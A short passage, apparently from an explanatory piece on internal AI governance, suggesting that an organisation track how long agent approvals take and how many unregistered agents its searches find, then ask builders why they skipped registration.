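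The shop could then track how long approvals take and how many unregistered agents each search finds. If both numbers rise after it tightens its rules, it should ask the people who built those agents why they didn't register them. Some may have found the process too slow, which the shop can fix with more reviewers or simpler forms, and others may not have known the process existed.
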